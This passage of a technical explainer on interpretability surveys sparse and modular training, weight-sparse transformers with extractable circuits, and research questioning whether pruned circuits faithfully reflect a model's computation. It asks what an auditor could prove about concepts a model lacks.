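| Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| Clusterability loss | 37.4 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 10.6 |
| Competing modules | 22.4 | 11.4 | 27.3 | 9.2 |

In the first layer, the difference between a module's own classes and the others is nearly the same with competition (11.0 points) as without it (10.6). Competition gives a clearly larger difference than ordinary training only in the second layer. The clusterability loss gives the largest difference in the first layer, but most of the classes belonged to a few of its modules. In every case, removing a module also lowered accuracy on classes that belonged to other modules. The classifier with competing modules was right on nearly 60 percent of images, so losing 22 or 27 points would still leave it recognising about a third of the images in the affected classes.

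The researchers also tried a version in which modules competed during training but all stayed active. The most active module was still a strong clue to the class, but it worked poorly when the others were switched off. An auditor who looked only at activity would see a module that seemed to specialise in dogs and might not realise that the network also relied on other modules to recognise them.

### Sparse activity and polysemantic units

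The same idea applies to single units. If few units can be active on any input, each might have to stand for something definite. Sharkey and colleagues list several functions that encourage this, including the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which Anthropic researchers tested in language models in 2022. SoLU multiplies each unit's value by its share of a total over the whole layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all units j)

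In a layer of four units, the values (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature that uses one unit keeps about 95 percent of its total strength. The values (1, 1, 1, 1) become (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so a feature spread evenly over all four units keeps 25 percent. This difference pushes training toward giving important features their own units.

The researchers found that a larger share of neurons became interpretable, but also saw signs that other features had become harder to find. To perform as well as ordinary models, the SoLU models needed an extra layer normalisation after the activation function. This step can scale up a pattern of many small values enough for later layers to use it. Features without their own neuron could survive in such patterns, and an auditor who looked only at strong activations would miss them.

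A stricter rule would allow only one active unit at a time, which would rule out combinations of active units. Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders gave a counterexample showing that this need not make units monosemantic. The reason is the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct next token a probability of p.

Suppose each text has exactly one of 100 equally common features, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The layer has ten units, and exactly one is active on each text. If a unit stands for n features, the best prediction when it is active gives each of their n tokens a probability of 1/n, at a cost of ln n. Consider two ways of dividing the features:

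- Nine units stand for one feature each, and the tenth stands for the other 91. The loss is 0 on 9 percent of texts and ln 91, or 4.51, on the rest, which averages 4.10.
- Every unit stands for ten features. The loss is ln 10, or 2.30, on every text.

The second division has a much lower loss, although all its units are polysemantic and nine of the ten units in the first are perfectly clear. Being certain about nine features does not make up for knowing almost nothing about the other 91. With squared error, the two divisions would have the same loss, because a unit with n features would have an expected error of 1 − 1/n, and the average over all texts would be 0.9 in both cases.

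This is also not superposition as Shi and colleagues define it, because no decoder can tell apart ten features that activate the same unit in the same way. Switching the unit off would affect all ten concepts. If the ten units were the only route to the output, the model could not distinguish those concepts, and an auditor could prove it. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past the layer, so later layers may still distinguish the concepts.

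## Circuits in transformers trained with mostly zero weights

A penalty on weights makes most of them small, but an auditor can prove that no path leads from one unit to another only if the missing weights are exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which almost every weight is exactly zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models predict the next token of Python code and are similar in design to GPT-2.

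### Keeping only the largest weights

In each training step, an ordinary optimiser updates all the weights, and then the program keeps the largest ones in each matrix and sets the others to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights. A weight at zero can return if a later update makes it large enough, so training also searches for where best to place the model's few connections. The fraction kept starts high and usually falls steadily over the first half of training. Gao and colleagues found that this gradual reduction helped substantially.

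The limit on nonzero weights also applies to biases and to the numbers that represent each token. Activations are mildly sparse too, with about one in four nonzero wherever the program restricts them. The model also has a dense table with a score for every pair of tokens, and it adds the current token's scores to its predictions. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It stores which tokens commonly follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to. An auditor who traces paths to the output has to include this table, but each entry is easy to interpret because it concerns only one token and one possible successor.

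*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a forum post about this approach, describes its main advantage as certainty that the interactions are sparse and free of interference weights. These are useless or harmful connections that arise in ordinary models when features share dimensions. This guarantee holds when each neuron and each channel (a single number in the residual stream) is treated as a feature. If a concept still occupies several channels, the connections between concepts can be less clear than those between channels.

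### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to each differently.

They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. Their circuits consist of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to another forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

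The search gives each node a number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the program freezes it at its average activation over the pretraining text. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. A switch that is either on or off has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Afterwards it looks for the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15. If the loss were the same on every example, this would mean giving the right answer a probability of e^(−0.15), or about 86 percent.

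The program repeats the search with 256 different settings for each model and task. It also rescales and shifts the circuit's final scores before measuring the loss, and Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this is justified in general.

Freezing nodes at their averages is a stricter test than copying activations between paired examples. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, though other pairs use other names. Copying an activation from one prompt to the other leaves anything that depends on the name unchanged, so a search based on copying would miss the part of the circuit that carries the name to where the model uses it. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues got good scores more easily by copying, but the circuits were unsatisfying. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but questions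 whether the circuits pruned under the stricter test match the model's own computation.

### Size, sparsity and capability

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges, across the tasks, as those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues also tested the circuits by ablating only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks became much worse, so the rest of the model could not fully compensate.

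Sparser models have smaller circuits but predict code less well. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves its predictions and makes its circuits smaller. For example, if a matrix connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others through 10,000 nonzero weights, each receiving unit has an average of ten. If both layers double in width and the number of nonzero weights stays the same, that average falls to five. There are also four times as many possible positions for those weights, so training can find more useful connections.

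More training data, by contrast, generally made the circuits larger, even though it improved the model's predictions. An auditor therefore can't assume that a better-trained model will be easier to examine, even at the same level of sparsity.

### How the model closes a string

The clearest circuit chooses the quotation mark that ends a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the test prompts, the string begins with an opening parenthesis and a quotation mark, which together form one token. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the computation in four steps:

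1. The model records a single opening quotation mark in one residual channel and a double one in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One, the quote detector, is positive for either mark. The other, the quote-type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value from there to the end of the string.
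4. A positive value makes the model predict a double closing mark, and a negative value a single one.

Attention turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the detector gives the opening mark a score of 8, while 49 other tokens have a score of 0. The opening mark then receives a weight of

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 49) ≈ 0.98

If the classifier is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is about +0.98 or −0.98.

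Suppose an auditor sets the detector to zero. The head then gives each of the 50 tokens a weight of 0.02, so its output shrinks to +0.02 or −0.02. If the auditor sets the classifier to zero instead, the head still attends to the opening mark, but its output is zero for both kinds of mark. The circuit therefore keeps "here is a quotation mark" and "this is a double quotation mark" in separate neurons, and the auditor can switch off one without the other. In the three-feature example at the start, deleting a unit could not switch off one feature alone.

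Gao and colleagues also checked the circuit's nodes on ordinary code and found that only some were monosemantic. As an especially clear example, they picked a channel that the attention head writes to, which is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere.

Together, the two neurons and the attention head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may carry the same information for use in other tasks, so deleting the four components could affect more than how the model closes strings.

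### How the model counts brackets

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The token for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and an attention head in layer 2 combines them into a single bracket detector. This head attends almost equally to all tokens, so its output is the average of the detector over the text so far. The model uses this average to measure nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then produces a strong output only if the average exceeds a threshold.

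Again with made-up numbers, suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the threshold separates a flat list from a nested one. But two opening brackets among 20 tokens also average 0.1, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite error, because it raises the count to two.

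Gao and colleagues produced both mistakes in the full model. Very long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The researchers could therefore use the circuit to predict an error on inputs outside the task. This is better evidence for the circuit than a good score on the examples used to find it.

To make the circuit this simple, the researchers had to remove some parts by hand. Although only 1 in 1,000 of the model's weights is nonzero, a head in layer 3 does essentially the same bracket counting as the one in layer 2 and writes to the same channel. They deleted the layer 3 contribution and scaled up the layer 2 one to compensate. This is reasonable in a diagram meant to explain the computation, but an auditor who wanted to remove bracket counting would need to know about both heads.

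### Why the outside connections matter

The researchers found these circuits by starting with pairs of prompts that differed in a known way. An auditor often has no such prompts, for example when looking for concepts nobody expected the model to have. The auditor would instead have to start from a neuron or channel, follow its connections and work out what they do. The more connections lead out of a circuit, the more irrelevant material the auditor would have to examine.

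The table compares the two circuits with a third, which tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines its value. A later head finds that place by matching the name, then copies the type to where the model uses it.

| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the network | Average per component |
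|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | about 10 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | about 14 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 | about 47 |

If the branches never meet, following connections for three steps leads to 1,000 components when each component has 10 connections, and to nearly 104,000 when each has 47. The simplified bracket circuit also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which would add another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the string circuit without task data, but think this would be difficult for the bracket-counting circuit.

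*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be understood individually, unlike in dense models. This may help with auditing.

To claim that a model lacks a concept, an auditor would have to follow all the connections, because the search for a circuit stops once it has found enough of the model to do the task. Since the connections branch, paths from one component can quickly reach much of the model, and the auditor would have to examine every component they reach.

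### Bridges to an existing model

The method so far requires training a new model, but most auditors want to examine one that already exists. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges that translate activations between them. Each bridge has an encoder from dense to sparse and a decoder from sparse to dense. The encoder is a linear map followed by a function that keeps only the largest values, and the decoder is linear. There is one bridge before each attention layer and each MLP.

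Training combines the usual prediction loss with three further terms:

- the error in translating each model's activations into the other's
- the difference between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid that starts with dense layers and switches to sparse ones
- the same difference for a hybrid that starts with sparse layers and switches to dense ones

The last two terms are meant to make the sparse layers function like the dense layers they replace. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP blocks, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to choose each block from one model or the other. Training uses only hybrids that switch from one model to the other once.

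The researchers tested the bridges by changing one node in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense one. In one test, they gave the model a string that began with a double quotation mark and moved a quote-type channel towards the value it would have for a single mark. The dense model became much more likely to end the string with a single mark. In another test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also changed the dense model's predictions in the expected direction, but less steeply.

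Both tests used the same four-layer dense model, each with a different sparse partner, and the researchers chose the nodes by hand. They call the results preliminary. The results support the claim that the sparse and dense models represent some concepts in corresponding ways. However, the dense model may have a circuit for a concept even if its sparse partner does not, because training makes the two models similar but not identical. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow subjects such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than trying to explain everything a large model does.

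### The cost of exact zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because most of a modern graphics chip's speed comes from units that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Training also has to calculate updates for weights that are currently zero, since any of them might become nonzero again.

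Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match dense ones. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way, or to explain one fully. They hope to build a series of interpretable models up to about the ability of GPT-3, and to look for the same kinds of circuit in larger dense models.

They had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses the same training rule on models with about 416 million weights, which predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Its sparsest model has 90 percent of its weights at zero, which leaves about 42 million nonzero weights, still in the tens of millions. That is 1 weight in 10, a much looser limit than 1 in 1,000.

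The simplicity of the tasks is another limit. In a comment on leogao's forum post announcing the work, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be very large, and think some behaviour may have no simple description.

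Gao and colleagues also report that in more complex tasks, a concept often remains spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less so than in dense models. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate. The node for list depth has distinct values for code outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list, so an auditor who recorded only whether it was active would miss the difference between flat and nested lists. They suggest that much wider models might separate more concepts, but that a small amount of superposition may be useful in a network of any width.

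### Making an existing model sparse

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes attention sparser in an already trained model. The paper reports that this preserved the original pretraining loss and produced circuits orders of magnitude smaller than those in dense models. The method mainly limits which tokens exchange information, so it does little to simplify the MLPs.

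Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on the weights themselves. They approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

This puts a new set of units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Each new unit takes a weighted sum of some of the inputs, given by A, and adds its result to some of the outputs, as given by B. With a fixed number of nonzero entries to use, the method chooses A and B to minimise the average of

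‖hW − hAB‖²

where h is a vector of activations from sample text. This concentrates accuracy on the inputs that the model normally receives. A version that uses no text stayed closer to W itself but preserved the model's predictions less well when few nonzero entries were allowed.

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small. Their method needed a few thousand tokens of text for a close replacement, while the trained alternatives, including a transcoder, needed about a million. They then compared circuits for four tasks, including the completion with "Mary". To keep the comparison fair, they used only replacements whose losses differed by at most 0.001. The new method needed fewer connections to preserve the model's behaviour, and ablating fewer connections was enough to disrupt it. The same was true when they replaced one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B.

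An exact factorisation with dense matrices needed more connections than the sparse one. So the advantage came from sparsity, and dividing the matrix into new units was not enough by itself.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small gave a loss of 3.90, because small errors in each matrix added up. Training the nonzero entries further, while keeping all the zeros, lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it needed 2.88 billion tokens, compared with 20.6 million for the converted model. Circuits in the two models were about equally good on two tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuits of the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance or even improved it, whereas ablating those of the converted model hurt performance, as expected.

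This is a large reduction, but the converted GPT-2 still has nearly a third as many nonzero weights as the original matrices. An MLP output matrix in GPT-2 Small has about 2.36 million weights. If half as many entries are nonzero, each of the 768 new units has roughly 1,500 connections, far more than the 41 edges in the whole string circuit. Tracing connections without task data would therefore still be slow.

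The approximation also leaves a remainder, W − AB, which an auditor of the original model would need to check for concepts that the sparse version has lost. Further training may add other differences. Yan and colleagues warn against treating every unit as independent or monosemantic. Of the six prominent units they examined in a circuit for comparing numbers, four seemed to concern numbers, quantities or measurements, and two seemed to concern syntax or names.

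### A cheaper limit on activations

A model can also have many possible features but use only a few at a time. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) puts a bottleneck that enforces this before every MLP. The bottleneck works somewhat like a sparse autoencoder, but it is part of the model from the start. The MLP receives a vector rebuilt from a few active features, so it can't use a feature the bottleneck leaves out. The layer also restores the original vector's overall size, so this one number can reach the MLP too.

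Storing millions of feature directions would take too much memory, so the model calculates each direction from the feature's number instead of learning it. It writes the number in binary and, for each entry of the direction, counts the ones in selected positions. The entry is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary. An entry based on the first and last digits is positive because both are ones, while an entry based on the first two digits is negative because only one of them is.

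With a suitable choice of positions, any two directions are nearly at right angles. In a stream of d numbers, their overlap is at most

2/√d + 1/d

or about 0.04 when d is 2,048. The overlap of the three directions in the earlier two-unit example was 0.5. To find the active features without checking them all, the model searches a hierarchy and looks only at the descendants of features that have already scored well.

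Mack and colleagues trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger one needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the loss that a dense model reached with 3 billion, and each token took 1.22 times as long to process. They estimate that their method takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model, which is much less than weight-sparse training takes.

They compared the features with those from sparse autoencoders trained on dense models, and had to edit fewer of the bottleneck's features to change the model's answer on three established tasks. The bottleneck also had almost no cases where a general feature stayed inactive because a more specific one had replaced it. A feature for Spanish that stays inactive on Spanish recipes, for example, would mislead an auditor about where the model uses the concept.

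But the features were harder to describe in words, scoring 0.80 in an automated test of descriptions, against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder. The researchers also applied the bottleneck only to the MLPs, because putting it before attention made the model less interpretable, though it predicted text about as well. A concept missing from the features that reach an MLP could still travel through the attention heads.

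### A language model with a known set of features

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a smaller model for checking interpretability methods. They trained the five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest are active on any token. Each MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, so researchers can test whether a method recovers them.

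Here the layers are wide and the stories are simple, and most neurons seem to have a clear role, although sparse activity can still produce polysemantic neurons, as the example with 100 features and ten units showed. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to predict which passages activated each neuron. It was right 86.6 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The figure was 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7 percent for one with equally wide layers.

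Korznikov and colleagues also extracted circuits for single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95 percent of that probability. For 14 of 15 further prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons met the same 95 percent standard, and the median size was 12.

Switching off the 11 neurons cut the probability of "eat" to nearly 0.2, about a fifth of its original value. That is still high for one word in a whole vocabulary. The circuit accounts for most of the prediction, but an auditor who deleted it would not remove the model's ability to predict "eat", even on this one sentence.

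Because the true vectors were known, Korznikov and colleagues could also test sparse autoencoders directly. They trained one with exactly the right number of features on the output of a middle layer. On average, the closest feature it found to each true vector had a similarity of only 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder reached 0.71. So a list of features extracted after training can be substantially wrong even when a sparse list exists and the method has enough features to represent it.

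Finally, they trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. Each sparse neuron mostly influenced about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, expressions of time and two unrelated patterns of word use. To remove a single original feature from the dense version, an auditor would have to change around 20 neurons, each of which is also used for many other features.

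## Whether the extracted circuits match what the model computes

Gao and colleagues compared circuits mainly by how small they are and how well they do a task. A circuit can do well on both measures and still work differently from the full model. In February 2026, Drori tested for this mismatch in a replication called *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse transformers, each with two layers, on stories written in simple English. The models had three tasks:

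- continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she"
- continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", to match the first name
- end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark

The original result mostly held up. At the same task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the gap was narrower. The circuits also looked interpretable.

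### Small circuits that work differently

Drori then made a nonsense version of the first task. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning still found a circuit that did this with a loss below 0.05, or about 95 percent accuracy. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task at a similar loss.

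An auditor could therefore be wrong to treat a working circuit as proof that the model uses a concept. The circuit here presumably relies on the model's own representation of the gender of names, but the rule that maps gender to "is" or "when" comes from the search. As a precaution, the auditor can also search for circuits for several nonsense rules, much as Hewitt and Liang tested probes on random tags. If the circuit for the real concept is not clearly smaller than those circuits, it is weak evidence that the model uses the concept.

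In the original model, one attention head attends from the last word back to the name. The circuit for the real pronoun task includes the nodes that determine what this head copies but none of those that determine where it attends, so in the circuit the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole sentence still gives the gender. Someone who read only the circuit would not learn that the head in the original model attends to the name.

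Some nodes also have a different meaning in the pruned circuit than in the original model. In one pruned circuit, a node separates questions from other sentences, but in the original model the same node's activation at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question. An auditor who labelled this node "question" and deleted it from the original model would probably not remove that concept.

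The fourth problem is that circuits can fail on kinds of prompt that were not used for pruning. In the second task, the two names in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could pick the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of such prompts, so it must mostly follow the first rule. Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule, so they gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

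### How a search can build a circuit

A pruning program that keeps ten nodes has to switch off thousands. A comment on Drori's post points out that there are many possible combinations of nodes to switch off. Nodes that matter to the computation can cancel each other out, and the program can adjust which of them are off until the remaining nodes give the desired answer.

Suppose ten nodes each raise the score of "is" relative to "when" by 1, and ten others each lower it by 1. The full model favors neither word, because the contributions add up to zero. If a program keeps five of the first ten nodes and switches off the other 15, the difference becomes 5, which gives "is" a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99 percent. There are 252 ways to choose these five nodes, and each gives a small, accurate circuit for choosing "is" over "when", even though the full model does not favor "is".

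Layer normalisation makes this easier. It divides the residual stream by its overall size, and Drori found that the stream just before the last normalisation is smaller in pruned models. For example, if the full model writes 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer and the stream has size 5, that component is 0.1 after normalisation. If pruning reduces the amount written from 0.5 to 0.1 but shrinks the stream to 0.2, the normalised component is 0.5, which is five times larger than in the full model even though the pruned model wrote only a fifth as much.

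*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes that keeping only a small subset of a model means ablating everything else, which puts the model in a state far from any it normally reaches. The distance depends on the subset, not on whether it is the real circuit.

### What the replication does not show

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. A sparse model may well have small, clear circuits that this kind of pruning misses.

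Drori's experiments also removed nodes differently from the original ones. Gao and colleagues froze the removed nodes at their average activations. Drori set them to zero, because this usually gave much smaller circuits, and later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones. Those circuits had about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The four failures are therefore direct evidence only about pruning with zeros. Gao and colleagues also used their bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes that the full model then made, and there is no similar evidence for the failed circuits.

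A result is hard to interpret if it depends on which value replaces the removed activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary choice and lists other options besides averages, such as the activation from another input or the constant that least harms the model's predictions. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) extracted circuits by replacing the removed activations with those from an altered prompt. When it used averages instead, circuits for completing a function's documentation scored 0.00 in two language models but still 0.92 in a third.

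The problem may also affect methods that do not prune for task performance. Drori expects attribution graphs, which trace how strongly features influence each other on a given prompt, to be more faithful because they are not pruned this way. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a failure in one tool for making these graphs, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each write to several later layers. In a small logical network whose workings were known, the transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same outputs.

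### Stricter tests

Drori tried to prevent the amplification by freezing layer normalisation. For each batch of text, the program recorded the sizes by which the full model divides its activations and used the same sizes in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, which suggests the unfrozen ones had benefited from the amplification. In the larger of the two models, the frozen circuits did better on same-gender prompts, but in the smaller one they did worse. Drori found this surprising and could not rule out an unlucky choice of search settings as the cause.

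Another remedy is to test a more detailed hypothesis about the circuit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses the hypothesis to determine which activations should be replaceable with activations from other inputs without changing the model's behaviour, and then replaces them. For example, if the hypothesis is that a node matters only because it carries the gender of the first name, the researcher can replace its activation on a sentence about Leo with its activation on one about Samuel. Any node that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can take its activation from a random sentence. If the model's predictions get worse, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model checks parentheses. Drori thinks the idea is on the right track but may be too strict.

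A third remedy is to switch off only some of the nodes outside the circuit, in many different combinations. If these nodes are irrelevant, it should not matter which of them are on. In the example with 20 nodes, switching on each of the 15 discarded nodes with probability one half lowers the average difference from 5 to 2.5. A difference of 2.5 still gives "is" a probability of 92 percent, so a random test could easily miss the problem. An adversarial test searches for the most damaging combination, which here has the ten nodes that favour "when" on and the other five off. The difference is then −5, and the probability of "is" falls below 1 percent.

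Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, ran such tests on an ordinary dense language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They did not use its neurons as the parts of a circuit. Instead, they wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to one direction:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

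Here vᵢ is the direction that part i reads, and uᵢ is the direction it writes to. A part can be fully on, fully off or anything in between. The whole model used about 10,000 parts, and on average about 205 of them mattered for any one token.

After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts of the model responsible for this prediction, first with the other parts turned off and then with the other parts at random and adversarial settings. The table gives the probability of "her" for the two circuits they found.

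| Search | Parts in the circuit | Other parts off | Other parts random | Other parts adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else off | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial settings | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit passes the random test but fails the adversarial test completely. It also works on "The lady lost", and its two paths make sense, since one carries femaleness forward from "princess" and the other uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. A 14-part circuit, found by a search that used only random settings, also fell below 0.0005 in the adversarial test. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts are enough to favour "her" but do not suppress other paths in the model that favour other words. The circuit that handles these paths much better is 25 times as large.

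Even 150 parts are not a full account, since the adversarial test still lowers the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. That test was fairly weak because the program improved its choice of settings only four times. In a separate test of the whole decomposition, the model's predictions changed moderately after 20 improvements and drastically after 320.

It is not clear how strong the test should be. With enough freedom, an adversarial program can add up tiny, accidental effects of unused parts until they break even a correct circuit. The comment on Drori's post describes making the program choose one setting for a whole batch of texts, so that it cannot exploit the quirks of a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that someone might actually perform. For an auditor who wants to claim that a concept is absent, those could include many combinations.

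For small networks, one can prove that no bad combination of values exists for the discarded components, instead of searching for one. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used neural network verification software to calculate limits on how far a circuit's output can differ from the full model's when the discarded components take any values they could reach on a given range of inputs. They extracted circuits from four small image networks and checked whether circuits found by the usual method, which replaces discarded components with zeros or averages, also met this stricter standard.

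| Image task | Zeros: circuits that passed | Averages: circuits that passed | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 46.4% | 33.3% | 90 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 38.0% | 40.5% | 48 minutes |
| Aircraft position on a taxiway | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits pass by construction, and they were about as large as the others. For the objects, they averaged 65.6 components, compared with 65.1 for the usual circuits found with zeros. So in these networks, the usual circuits often failed because they contained the wrong components, and fixing them did not require adding more. However, the usual searches took less than a second, and verification does not yet work on large language models.

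None of these tests settles whether sparse models keep their advantage when the circuits have to be faithful. Drori lists testing this as a next step, once there is a good measure of faithfulness and a pruning method whose circuits do well on it.

### Other circuits for the same concept

Even a faithful circuit may not be the only place where the model holds a concept. Hadad and colleagues give a small logical network that makes this easy to see. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1. Let x₁ be 1 if a text is about chess, and x₂ be 1 if it is in Spanish. The network has six units:

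- unit 1 holds x₂
- units 2 and 3 both hold x₁
- units 4 and 5 are both 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1
- unit 6 is always 0

The output is 1 if an odd number of units are 1. Units 2 and 3 cancel, as do 4 and 5, so the output equals x₂. The smallest circuit is unit 1 alone, but units 2 and 4 by themselves also give the right output.

If an auditor deletes unit 1, the other units cancel, so the output is 0 for every text and no behavioural test can detect the concept of Spanish. Of the five claims of absence, "not used" is then true, but "not readable" is false, because units 2 and 4 together still determine whether the text is Spanish. If someone then deletes units 3 and 5 as well, the concept comes back, because the output equals x₂ again.

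Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) looked for this kind of duplication in GPT-2, using the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" or "John". They found one circuit, then searched for a second with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. Both circuits got every example right. The first had 1,158 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and the second had 1,289, but they shared only 96.

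Both circuits also passed the usual test of necessity. When the researchers removed either one and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Yet removing the first circuit left all but 96 of the second one's connections in place. A sharp drop in performance after an ablation therefore does not show that little of the concept remains. As in the logical network, the rest of the model may contain another route whose effect is masked by other components.

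Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task normally coexist in the model, unlike backups that become active only after damage. They found a circuit of just three connections and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of them. But they set the removed connections to zero, so some of these circuits may be products of the kind of cancellation described above. If so, GPT-2 may have fewer separate mechanisms than the results suggest. Even then, an auditor could not tell from one circuit alone where else the model holds the concept.

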